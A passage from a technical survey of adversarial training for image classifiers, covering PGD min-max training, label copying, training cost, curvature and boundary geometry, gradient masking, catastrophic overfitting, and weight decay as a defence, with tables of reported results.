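In their control experiment with random points, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained with two kinds of noise. The error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2% when the noise moved every pixel up or down by exactly ε, and 90.4% when it changed each pixel by an amount drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε.

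A linear model shows why neither kind of noise helped much. Suppose that each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit has a weight of size w. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε, matching the sign of its weight, shifts the score by 784wε. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only √784 wε = 28wε, or one twenty-eighth as large. Half the time, that shift is in the harmless direction. Even a shift of three standard deviations is only about a tenth of the attacker's. Training on noisy copies is therefore almost the same as training on clean digits.

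In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) argued for training on Gaussian noise rather than adversarial examples, because adversarial training strengthens a model in only a few directions, usually one per input, while noise explores many. This objection has some force against training on a fixed set of examples, but less against training that computes a new direction for every image in every epoch. Their defence combined training on noisy images with a cap on the output of each unit in the network. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported that an existing attack, used without modification, defeated it 100% of the time.

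### Training on the worst case alone

Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean inputs and trained on perturbed ones only. Their objective is

min over θ of E [ max over permitted δ of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Bai, Luo and colleagues, in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, trace this min-max form to two earlier groups, Huang and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues' main addition was to solve the inner problem with PGD. It is still in use: *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains its robust models on the same objective.

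The objective doesn't strictly need a separate term for the clean loss. Since δ = 0 is always permitted, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the clean loss, so reducing the worst-case loss also lowers the upper bound on the clean loss. If the worst-case loss for an input is close to zero, no permitted perturbation can fool the model on that input. This holds only for the true maximum, though, which PGD may underestimate.

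The update in step 5 also needs justification, because it uses the gradient at one perturbed input, while the goal is to lower the maximum loss over all of them. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. They acknowledged that the theorem's conditions don't hold for their networks, because the loss has kinks and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also makes the point about approximation.

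*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) summarises a more serious problem that Latorre and colleagues later found. A training step based on a single perturbed example can raise the worst-case loss, even if the search has found the exact worst case, because the step may make the model more vulnerable to a different perturbation of the same input.

In the two-feature example, if the last coefficient is 10, the corners (0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) tie at m = 0, and no other value of that coefficient does better. A step computed at either corner changes the coefficient and pushes m above zero at the other corner. To avoid this, Latorre and colleagues combine the gradients from several adversarial examples of each input. The simple update still seems to work well enough in practice. Mądry and colleagues measured the worst-case loss with PGD and saw it fall steadily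 throughout training.

Their best-known result is for CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a training attack of seven steps of 2/255 each.

| Attack on the trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made against a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made against an ordinary network | 86.0% |

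The same architecture, widened for more capacity, reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. The defence therefore lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, a loss that later objectives such as TRADES let the developer adjust. Robust accuracy was at most 45.8%, which Mądry and colleagues called "still far from satisfactory". On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, their network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. The CIFAR-10 network almost perfectly withstood examples made against an undefended network, so testing it only with those would have greatly overstated its robustness.

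### Injection as a change of distribution

Papernot and colleagues interpret injection as a change to the training distribution. Learning theory normally assumes that training and test inputs come from the same probability distribution, and its guarantees concern the average loss under that distribution. An attacker picks inputs that the distribution almost never produces, so a model can be wrong on all of them and still have an excellent test score. Injecting adversarial examples makes such inputs more probable during training, so errors on them add to the training loss. Using the mixed objective with equal weights is in effect the same as sampling a clean input half the time and a perturbed one the other half.

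Ordinary data augmentation, such as shifting or mirroring photographs, also changes the training distribution. But it adds images that resemble those the model will receive in normal use, while adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur by chance.

Papernot and colleagues warn that defenders should include examples from every known attack, because the training doesn't adapt to attacks it hasn't covered. The interpretation of adversarial training as filling regions of input space fits best when the set of examples is fixed. In practice, the attacker's distribution depends on the model and shifts whenever the weights change. Papernot and colleagues therefore also describe the problem as a game in which the defender publishes a classifier and the attacker responds to it.

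The min-max objective addresses part of the warning. If the loss is low at the worst point in the box, it is low at every other point in the box, whichever attack finds it. The loss may still be high for perturbations outside the box.

### The copied label

A perturbed image keeps the original image's label, and nobody checks it before training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compares the method to active learning, in which a person labels new points on request, but with the person replaced by a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". The method therefore assumes that no permitted perturbation changes the correct label.

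In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance between the closest training images with different labels. It was 0.212 on CIFAR-10, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031, and 0.737 on MNIST. If this distance is more than twice the limit, the boxes of allowed perturbations around differently labelled images don't overlap, so no point can receive conflicting labels. A dataset of house-number photographs had a few exceptions, including one image that appeared twice with different labels.

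But a label can be wrong without conflicting with another label. Many possible images lie between a 3 and the nearest 5 in the training set, and people would call some of them 5s. To find such images, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered 100 MNIST digits within a given limit on the size of the change and asked people what they saw. A change counted as a success if more than 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

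| Budget (L∞) | Automated changes | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues used the smaller of these budgets, 0.3, for MNIST. Boxes of that size around differently labelled digits don't overlap, because the closest such digits are 0.737 apart, more than twice the budget. Even so, changes within the budget could turn about a fifth of the digits into a different digit. A model that trains on such an image with its old label learns a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model that was certified not to change its answers within a budget of 0.4 for 87% of test digits. It agreed with people on only 12% of the images made by hand.

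The usual CIFAR-10 budget is much smaller, but some perturbed images still no longer fit their labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) judged this to be true of 727 of the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best model, or about 7% of the whole test set. The figure is rough because the judges were three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4. The images came from a test attack, but preliminary results suggested that attacks during training produce some like them.

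Label copying may also become less reliable as training succeeds. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) analyses a simplified problem with one feature closely tied to the correct label and many loosely tied to it. Attacks on an ordinary classifier alter the loosely tied features, which doesn't change the correct label, but attacks on a robust classifier have to alter the closely tied one. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that if perturbation changes how likely each label is to be correct while the assigned labels stay the same, the training set contains label errors, even if every original label was right.

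Copying the original image's label is still a reasonable rule when the perturbation budget ε is small, because most perturbed images still look like what they were. The rule becomes less reliable as ε grows, so a developer can't make a model more robust simply by raising ε.

### What the search costs

A K-step attack computes K gradients before the one that updates the weights, so each training step takes about K + 1 times as much computation as usual. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports a slowdown of 3 to 30 times in practice. In its experiments, training a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD took 5,418 minutes, nearly four days, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training. Other groups had used 53 and 128 high-end graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet.

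Free adversarial training computes the gradients for the weights and the input in a single backward pass through the network, so the input gradient takes almost no extra computation. It uses the weight gradient to update the weights and the input gradient to update the perturbation. It repeats this on the same batch several times so that the perturbation can build up, and cuts the number of epochs by the same factor.

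Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM and added a random starting point. They also used techniques from a competition for fast training, such as lower numerical precision and a learning rate that rises and then falls.

| CIFAR-10 training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Shafahi and colleagues) | 95.0% | 0% | 780 |
| PGD, 7 steps (Shafahi and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 |
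| "Free", 8 repeats (Shafahi and colleagues) | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps, with speed tricks (Wong and colleagues) | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |
| FGSM, random start, with speed tricks (Wong and colleagues) | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |

The two groups used different networks, and Wong and colleagues tested with a stronger attack, so only comparisons within each group are reliable. In Wong and colleagues' runs, the single-step method was nearly six times as fast as PGD, but its robust accuracy was more than four points lower. With a larger step size, or without the random start, its robust accuracy dropped to zero. Researchers were still seeking a remedy in 2026 (*SORA*).

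Researchers who want the highest robust accuracy still use attacks with several steps. Bartoldson and colleagues used a ten-step attack, which multiplied the computation in each training step by nine. Training their best CIFAR-10 model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

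## Why adversarial training smooths the decision boundary

When researchers say that adversarial training "smooths" a classifier, they can mean three different effects. The input gradient shrinks, so a small change to an image raises the loss less. The curvature falls, so the gradient changes less from one point to the next and the decision boundary bends less. The boundary also moves farther from the images.

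Robustness is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, which small gradients or low curvature do not guarantee. Dividing all of a network's output scores by ten makes their gradients ten times smaller but changes no labels, so the boundary stays where it was. A linear classifier has no curvature, yet the tilted boundary in Tanay and Griffin's example passed within 0.16 of both points. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) notes in a footnote that how easily an attacker can fool a classifier depends on how far away the boundary is, whatever its shape. In neural networks, though, attackers can tend to use the directions in which the boundary is most curved.

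### Smaller gradients

Adversarial training shrinks the gradient because its objective contains, to a first approximation, a charge for large gradients. FGSM rests on the first-order Taylor expansion of the loss, which treats the loss as linear near the image x. Under an L∞ budget, it predicts that an attacker can raise the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient g, written ‖g‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries:

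worst loss within the budget ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁.

Training on the worst case therefore reduces both the clean loss and the size of the gradient, and ε sets the weight on the gradient. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, derive the same result for other norms. An L2 budget penalizes the gradient's L2 norm, and an L1 budget penalizes its largest entry by magnitude.

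Suppose a network gives the correct class of a CIFAR-10 image a probability of 95%, a loss of 0.05, and the gradient's 3,072 entries have an average size of 0.01, so their sizes sum to about 31. With ε = 8/255, or 0.031, an attacker can raise the loss by about 0.96, which cuts the probability of the correct class to 36%. If the average size were only 0.001, the same attack would raise the loss by less than 0.1 and cut the probability only to 86%. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between these two networks, because the clean loss is 0.05 in both.

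This isn't the whole explanation, because penalizing the gradient without running an attack doesn't work as well as adversarial training. Helland and VanHoudnos tried it on CIFAR-10, with a penalty 64 times as large as the one in the formula. Under a 50-step PGD attack, the network did better than undefended ones but worse than networks trained on FGSM or PGD examples. It was also less accurate on clean images than the FGSM- and PGD-trained networks.

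TRADES, a form of adversarial training, adds a penalty to the clean loss for changes in the output under perturbation. Helland and VanHoudnos also raised the weight of that penalty from 6 to 10,000, which made smoothness practically the only goal. The resulting network labelled every image "ship", so no perturbation could change its output, but it classified only one image in ten correctly.

### Lower curvature

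A charge on the gradient falls short because the gradient at the image describes the loss only very close to the image. Farther out the gradient changes, and the next term of the expansion accounts for this:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here gᵀδ is the linear term that FGSM maximises, g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ. H is the Hessian, a square table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each feature changes. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and a large positive eigenvalue means the slope gets steeper as the input moves in that direction. Doubling the budget doubles the gradient term but quadruples the curvature term.

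Along a single direction with slope s and curvature ν, the loss has risen by c after a distance of

r = (s/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/s²) − 1).

Suppose a two-class network has a loss of 0.05 on some image, and the slope of the loss there is 1. The network changes its answer when the probability of the correct class drops to one half, where the loss is 0.69, so c is 0.69 − 0.05 = 0.64.

| Curvature | Distance to the boundary |
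|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.10 |

The gradient at the image is the same in all three rows, so a penalty on the gradient would treat the three networks alike.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) uses this formula to bound the L2 distance to the boundary from both sides, assuming the quadratic approximation holds. The full length of the gradient and the largest curvature give the lower bound. Replacing the gradient's length with the slope along the most curved direction gives the upper bound. The bounds coincide if the gradient points in that direction, and in real networks it comes fairly close. The average cosine of the angle between the two was 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

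To measure the effect on curvature, they trained an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 (a widely used 18-layer image network) for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. Starting from a finished network isolated the effect of those examples. They then estimated all 3,072 curvatures at 100 random test images by comparing gradients a short distance apart, since the network's output scores are piecewise linear and exact second derivatives would have been useless. In the original network, a few directions were strongly curved and the rest were almost flat. The extra training greatly reduced the large curvatures, as it also did on a dataset of house-number photographs.

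Flattening the loss also made simple attacks almost as effective as elaborate ones. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the usual size.

| Attack | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

FGSM misses many of the errors that PGD finds in the original network, because the gradient changes direction along the path from the input. In the fine-tuned network, the gradient's direction hardly changes, so FGSM's single step finds nearly all the errors that PGD finds in 20 steps.

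Lower curvature might still be only a by-product of adversarial training. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised it directly and didn't train on adversarial examples at all. For each image they took a short step of length h in the FGSM direction z, and added to the loss a multiple of

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

which is the squared change in the gradient over that step. They applied this penalty for 20 epochs to networks that had already had ordinary training.

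| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, ordinary training | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet, curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the two methods comparable and conclude that the fall in curvature drives the gain in robustness. That seems right for most of the gain, but the penalty fell short of adversarial training by 7.4 points on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger. They suggest that the gap may exist because adversarial training has effects that a second-order approximation misses, or because they chose the settings badly. The penalty also doesn't isolate curvature perfectly, since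 it is small when both gradients are small.

The result held under the stronger attacks they tried. With 100 PGD steps, the larger network's accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and under an attack that uses no gradients it was 44.5%. These checks predate AutoAttack, the set of attacks that has since become the standard test. The curvature penalty has not replaced adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, considered it with two similar penalties and concluded that such methods don't beat standard adversarial training.

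Adversarial training makes a network both more linear and less steep around each image. This doesn't contradict Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, because a linear function is easy to attack only if its slope, added up over thousands of features, is steep.

### A flatter and more distant boundary

The curvature of the loss around an image isn't the curvature of the decision boundary, which lies some distance away. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary itself around 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class.

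For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. They then searched for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then for the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50. To locate the decision boundary between these directions, they searched along 100 random combinations of them for the point where the label changes.

They did this for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for one adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 0.5. We can calculate from their reported accuracies how many of the 100 images had no boundary that the search could find within a given L2 distance.

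| L2 distance | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

The ordinary network was vulnerable in many directions. Even in the tenth perpendicular direction, its boundary was within 0.5 of all 100 images, while the adversarially trained network's boundary was that close to four. As Paiton and colleagues added directions, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. The boundary was seldom much farther away in the directions between them, which is further evidence against scattered pockets of adversarial examples.

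They measured curvature at ten boundary points for each of 50 images. A surface that bends like a circle of radius r in some direction has a curvature of 1/r in that direction, and a flat surface has zero curvature. The calculation needs second derivatives, so they trained versions of the ResNet-50 with smooth units. Adversarial training brought the curvatures closer to zero, more clearly in the directions an attacker would use than in random ones.

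Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the decision boundary much more than the architecture did. When they repeated the measurements on a larger network, a WideResNet-70-16, the two ordinarily trained networks gave similar results. The two adversarially trained networks differed somewhat, but far less than either differed from the ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. The larger one was more robust, and its boundary was farther from the images. The comparison is narrow because the two architectures are closely related, and for the larger one they measured curvature around only ten images.

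They also point out that earlier studies, including several by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, used a different curvature formula in almost every paper and gave no derivations. They derive their own formula, and it supports the earlier conclusion that adversarial training flattens the boundary.

### Flat near each image, more folded between them

A boundary can be flatter near every image and still be more complex as a whole. In the ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues studied, adversarial training made the mix of classes around each image more varied for eight of the ten classes, and in the larger network it did so for six. This hints at a more complex boundary, because if more regions meet around an image, the boundary there may have more pieces, however flat each piece is.

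Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, define complexity as the number of flat pieces in the boundary and ask when robustness requires more pieces. Three points in a plane can illustrate their argument. Two points of class A lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and one point of class B lies at (0, 0.4). A single straight line, such as the horizontal one at height 0.2, separates the classes.

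Suppose the classifier must now be right everywhere within 0.5 of each point. A classifier can do this because points of different classes are 1.08 apart, so the discs around them don't overlap. But the disc around the B point contains (0, 0), which lies exactly between the two A points. No straight line can have (0, 0) on one side and both A points on the other, so the boundary has to bend.

The same reasoning applies in 3,072 dimensions. Barring special alignments, a flat surface can always separate an image from its 3,072 nearest neighbours of another class, unless the image moves into their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. Kienitz and colleagues computed how far each CIFAR-10 training image would have to move to reach that hull, and the shortest distance was 0.578 in the L2 norm. The closest two images of different classes are 2.751 apart, so with any perturbation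 radius between 0.578 and 1.375, the balls around images of different classes don't overlap, but the decision boundary may need an extra bend to separate them. On MNIST, the shortest distance to a hull is more than half the distance between the closest digits of different classes, so the method is inconclusive.

Paiton and colleagues use an L2 budget of 0.5, just below the CIFAR-10 threshold. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 allows L2 distances of up to 1.74, well above the threshold. But a perturbation within that L∞ budget can reach a given point of the convex hull only if no pixel value has to change by more than 8/255.

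Kienitz and colleagues took thirteen robust CIFAR-10 networks and retrained each architecture from scratch without the defence. For the 132 cases in which an image was closest to its projection onto the convex hull, they checked whether each network gave the projected point the same label as the image. In the four pairs of networks with full results, the robust networks kept the label in 79% to 94% of cases and the ordinary ones in 50% to 62%. Keeping the label requires the extra bend in the boundary, so they conclude that robust networks learn more complex boundaries.

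The evidence is indirect, because it consists of labels at 132 points and nobody counted the pieces of any boundary. The argument also assumes that an extra bend around one image makes the whole boundary more complex. Most of the projected points are blurred pictures without a recognisable object, so it isn't obvious that a network should still give them the original label. When Kienitz and colleagues added a larger set of such points to the training data under the original labels, test accuracy fell. Still, the geometric argument is sound, and it explains how a boundary can become smoother locally but more complex overall. The boundary has to bend between the images to stay far from all of them, which may take more parameters.

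### Gradient masking

The gradient and curvature at an image predict the worst loss only if the loss behaves the same way throughout the perturbation budget. If the loss is a step function, the prediction can fail badly, because the slope and curvature are zero everywhere except at the step, which can be arbitrarily close to the image.

A network's loss gradient can also vanish without its decision boundary moving. Suppose the correct class in a two-class network leads by 2 in the output scores, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every label unchanged but raises the lead to 200. The gradient of the loss is then about 10⁻⁸⁵ times the original slope of the scores, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. FGSM uses the sign of this gradient to perturb the input, so it now leaves the input unchanged. A tester who relied on FGSM would report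 that the network is robust, although the network still misclassifies the same adversarial examples.

Several early defences did little more than mask gradients. Papernot and colleagues discuss deep contractive networks, which are trained with a penalty on outputs that change sharply with the input at the training points, and defensive distillation, in which a second network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a first. Both make the output flatter close to the training data.

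Their survey explains that this isn't enough because an attacker who finds no usable gradient in the defended model can use the gradients of an undefended substitute to mount a transfer attack. According to the survey, this attack is likely to work against any defence that makes errors harder to find but doesn't remove them. Adversarial training is meant to remove the errors.

Adversarial training can still end in gradient masking if the attack used in training is too weak. In the two-feature model from the discussion of PGD, the wrong class leads by m = −0.4 + 4u + v − 30uv, and FGSM went to the corner (0.1, 0.1) and missed the worst one, (0.1, −0.1). Suppose training only on the FGSM corner changes the last coefficient from −30 to −60. At that corner m falls from −0.2 to −0.5, so the training loss improves, but at the worst corner m rises from +0.2 to +0.5. The gradient at the unaltered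 input is still (4, 1), so FGSM keeps going to the harmless corner. Training has lowered the loss by making m more curved, and the model is now less robust.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* described this failure in real networks in 2017. Networks trained against a single-step attack developed sharp curvature near the data, which made the attack's linear approximation useless. They learned to make the attack produce weak perturbations instead of learning to resist strong ones, and they remained vulnerable to transferred examples and to attacks that took a small random step before computing the gradient. The 2017 version of training with such a random step didn't solve the problem. Wong and colleagues note that it restricted the random step and the gradient step too much, and that the resulting models don't withstand full-strength PGD.

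### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training often works for a while and then fails abruptly, a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) explains.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM, which needs less compute, had been an adequate substitute for PGD.

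They traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity, which they measure by gradient alignment. For each image they compute the gradient at the image and at a random point in the box around it, and take the cosine of the angle between the two. The average is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the box and close to 0 if the gradients are unrelated. It fell sharply when the collapse happened. Network size doesn't explain the collapse, because they also produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer and only a few filters.

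Wong and colleagues thought their random starting point prevented the collapse by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with a version of PGD that used only corners of the box. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so variety inside the box made no difference.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes perturbations shorter. Some features start near one limit and hit it before completing the step, while others start near the opposite limit and end up well inside the box. With Wong and colleagues' recommended settings, the average perturbation is about as long as one that changes every feature by 7/255 instead of 8/255. The error of the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the length, so the shorter perturbation reduces the error by about a quarter. Plain FGSM with a step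 of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4% robust accuracy, nearly the same as the 45.6% with a random start. With a full step of 8/255, it reached only 36.4%. All three runs used early stopping, which means using the network saved before any collapse.

A random start therefore only shifts the problem to larger budgets. In experiments, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255. With early stopping, a network trained at 16/255 kept 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD.

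Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It also prevented the collapse at larger perturbation budgets and brought FGSM training close to ten-step PGD. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found that aligning the output scores instead of the gradients worked better and halved the training time. They then replaced the alignment with noise added to the image before the attack.

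A related method, N-FGSM, uses stronger noise and, according to *SORA*, does not clip the result back to the box. Its perturbations are longer than plain FGSM's, so shortening perturbations can't be the only thing that helps. Other methods adjust the step size during training. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) still lists catastrophic overfitting as a risk for many fast methods.

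Pan (2026), *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Pan retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. When measured once per epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Two consecutive checkpoints, 100 batches apart, fall on either side of the collapse.

| | Before | 100 batches later |
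|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the weights do. Networks with the averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under PGD throughout the collapse. After the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, while the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. On this account, the weights drift, and training doesn't reverse the drift because it hardly affects the training loss.

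The proposed remedy is to measure accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images after every epoch, and to reset the weights to their running average if it drops too far. On CIFAR-10, Pan's training method collapsed in half of the runs without the reset and in none with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%. The reset doesn't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan had to combine the reset with penalties that keep the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images close together.

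Nobody has established why the drift ends in collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that a collapsing network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern hidden in its input. The comparison would help explain why accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so a network that learned to recognise the perturbation could infer the label from it.

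### Telling real smoothness from false

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues consider a defence truly robust only if it moves the decision boundary away from the data. Testers can't measure that distance exactly for a large network, so when an attack fails, they look for signs that it failed for some other reason.

The simplest check is to add steps to the attack. If the network is smooth, a longer attack should find only slightly more errors. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' fine-tuned network, for example, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under 20-step PGD. A large gap suggests that the gradient is misleading. The longer attack must have enough steps to reveal the gap. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, accuracy was still 86% under three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD broke the network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 50 steps and ten random starts for each image.

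Running an attack for more steps doesn't help if the gradient is zero at every point it reaches. Testers therefore also try attacks that don't need the defended model's gradients, which either query the model's outputs or transfer examples from a substitute model. These attacks use less information than a white-box attack, so they should succeed less often. If they succeed more often, the white-box attack is missing errors. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network passes this check, because PGD run directly on it fooled it much more often than examples transferred from a separately trained copy did.

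Another check is to raise the attack budget ε. With a large enough budget, an attacker can turn any picture into one of a different class, so accuracy should fall steadily as ε grows. If accuracy levels off well above chance, the attack is probably stuck. Helland and VanHoudnos plotted accuracy for budgets up to 50/255, more than six times the budget used in training.

Testers can also measure local linearity directly, which gives some warning during training. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robust accuracy collapsed only afterward, so a developer who checks once per epoch would miss the warning.

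## Making the model simpler as a defence

Adversarial training produces a smoother classifier, but it takes a lot of computation because each training step requires several attack steps. A developer could instead restrict the model so that it is less able to form an irregular decision boundary. The usual methods are weight decay, which penalises large weights during training; pruning, which deletes weights from a trained network; and using a smaller network.

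A model with few or small weights has less freedom to behave oddly between its training examples, where attackers look. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, takes almost no extra computing time, and it can't overfit to an attack because it doesn't train on one. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) stress this last advantage most in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. They argue that developers should aim for the model that generalises best overall, because they may not foresee how an attacker or a faulty sensor will alter an input. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries fit this view, since the worst tilts don't improve accuracy and regularisation discourages them.

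### Simple and complex versions of the same classifier

The idea works well in small experiments. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues trained complex and simple versions of several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The two versions of each kind had similar clean accuracy. Their neural network had two hidden layers of 50 units, and the simple version differed only in having weight decay. They then ran a white-box attack with an L2 budget of 1 on the five kinds of classifier that have usable gradients.

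In all five kinds, the simple version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under attack. The difference was statistically significant for each over ten repetitions, and again for classifiers that detect Android malware.

Demontis and colleagues warn that such comparisons are valid only within one kind of classifier. The nonlinear classifiers tended to be less vulnerable than the linear ones, although linear classifiers are simpler. The experiment therefore supports regularising a given model, but not replacing it with a simpler type. Telling 8s from 9s is also an easy task, on which a heavily restricted model loses little accuracy.

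Simplicity helps attackers too. If an attacker with an L2 budget of ε makes an example against a substitute model, the target's loss rises by about

ε ‖g‖₂ cos θ,

where g is the target's input gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. Weight decay on the target reduces ‖g‖₂. But a simple substitute usually produces attacks that transfer better, because its loss depends less on which training examples it happened to receive.

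*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures complexity by the density of a network's linear regions near the data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of such units divides the input space into regions and is linear within each. Late in training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the regions near the data became sparser while robustness improved. In a two-layer network trained on part of MNIST, this drop in density came earlier when weight decay was stronger. That correlation doesn't show that weight decay produced the gain in robustness.

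### Logistic regression in full

Logistic regression is simple enough for an exact comparison of weight decay and adversarial training. Suppose a model has to tell 3s from 7s. It computes a score wᵀx + b, the weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and answers "3" if the score is positive. Let y be +1 for a 3 and −1 for a 7. The margin, y(wᵀx + b), is then positive when the answer is right. The loss is ζ(−margin), where

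ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ).

This function is almost zero when z is very negative and almost equal to z when z is large.

With an L∞ budget of ε, FGSM finds the worst perturbation for this model and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b)),

while L1 weight decay minimises the average of

ζ(−y(wᵀx + b)) + λ‖w‖₁.

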